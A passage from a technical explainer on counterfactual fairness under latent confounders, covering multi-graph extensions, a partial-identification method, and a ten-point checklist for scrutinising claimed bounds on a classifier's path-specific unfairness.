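This extension uses single estimates of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for each graph, so it does not cover latent confounders. An analyst could combine the two extensions by putting ranges into each $G^{(j)}$, but Chikahara tests them only separately.

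*Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* also accepts several causal graphs, and does allow for unobserved variables. It draws many causal models that fit the data and calculates the unfairness under each. The paper suggests approximating the worst case by the smallest and largest values drawn. The method is designed for assessing fairness rather than for training a classifier, and using these values as limits in a training penalty would be risky, because a finite number of draws can miss the extremes and make the range too narrow. Drawing more models reduces this risk.

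### Checking a claimed guarantee

Someone who has to judge a claim that a classifier is individually fair despite latent confounders can work through these checks:

1. Establish whether the claim concerns the classifier's predictions or the final decisions. A guarantee for predictions does not cover an official who can overrule them.
2. Write out $Y_\pi$ with the setting of every input, such as $h(1,R(0),M(0))$, and compare it with the formula for the bounds. If the formula takes $R$ from the group with $A=1$, it is for different pathways.
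3. Check whether the effect needs bounds at all. For a direct pathway, switching the attribute on each baseline record and rerunning the classifier may be enough.
4. List the hidden causes that the bounds allow. The bounds of Miles and colleagues fail if the attribute itself shares a hidden cause with a mediator, or if selection into the data creates a similar association.
5. Ask for the upper limit on the PIU, calculated on data not used for training and with a margin for sampling error. A small average effect is not a substitute, and neither is a large $\lambda$.
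6. Compare the accuracy with that of a constant prediction and of a well-trained classifier without the unfair inputs. Both have a PIU of zero, whatever the latent confounders, so a penalised classifier has to be more accurate than both to be worth its remaining unfairness.
7. Look at how the predictions vary within groups of equally qualified people. If nearly everyone gets the same decision, the low limit may come from that alone.
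8. Find out who could bear the remaining unfairness, since even a low PIU can fall entirely on one small group.
9. If the claim relies on several candidate graphs, ask for the limit under each one. An average can hide a useless limit under the correct graph.
10. Recalculate the limit when the applicants change. If strength or number of children becomes more or less common, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ can change even though the classifier stays the same.
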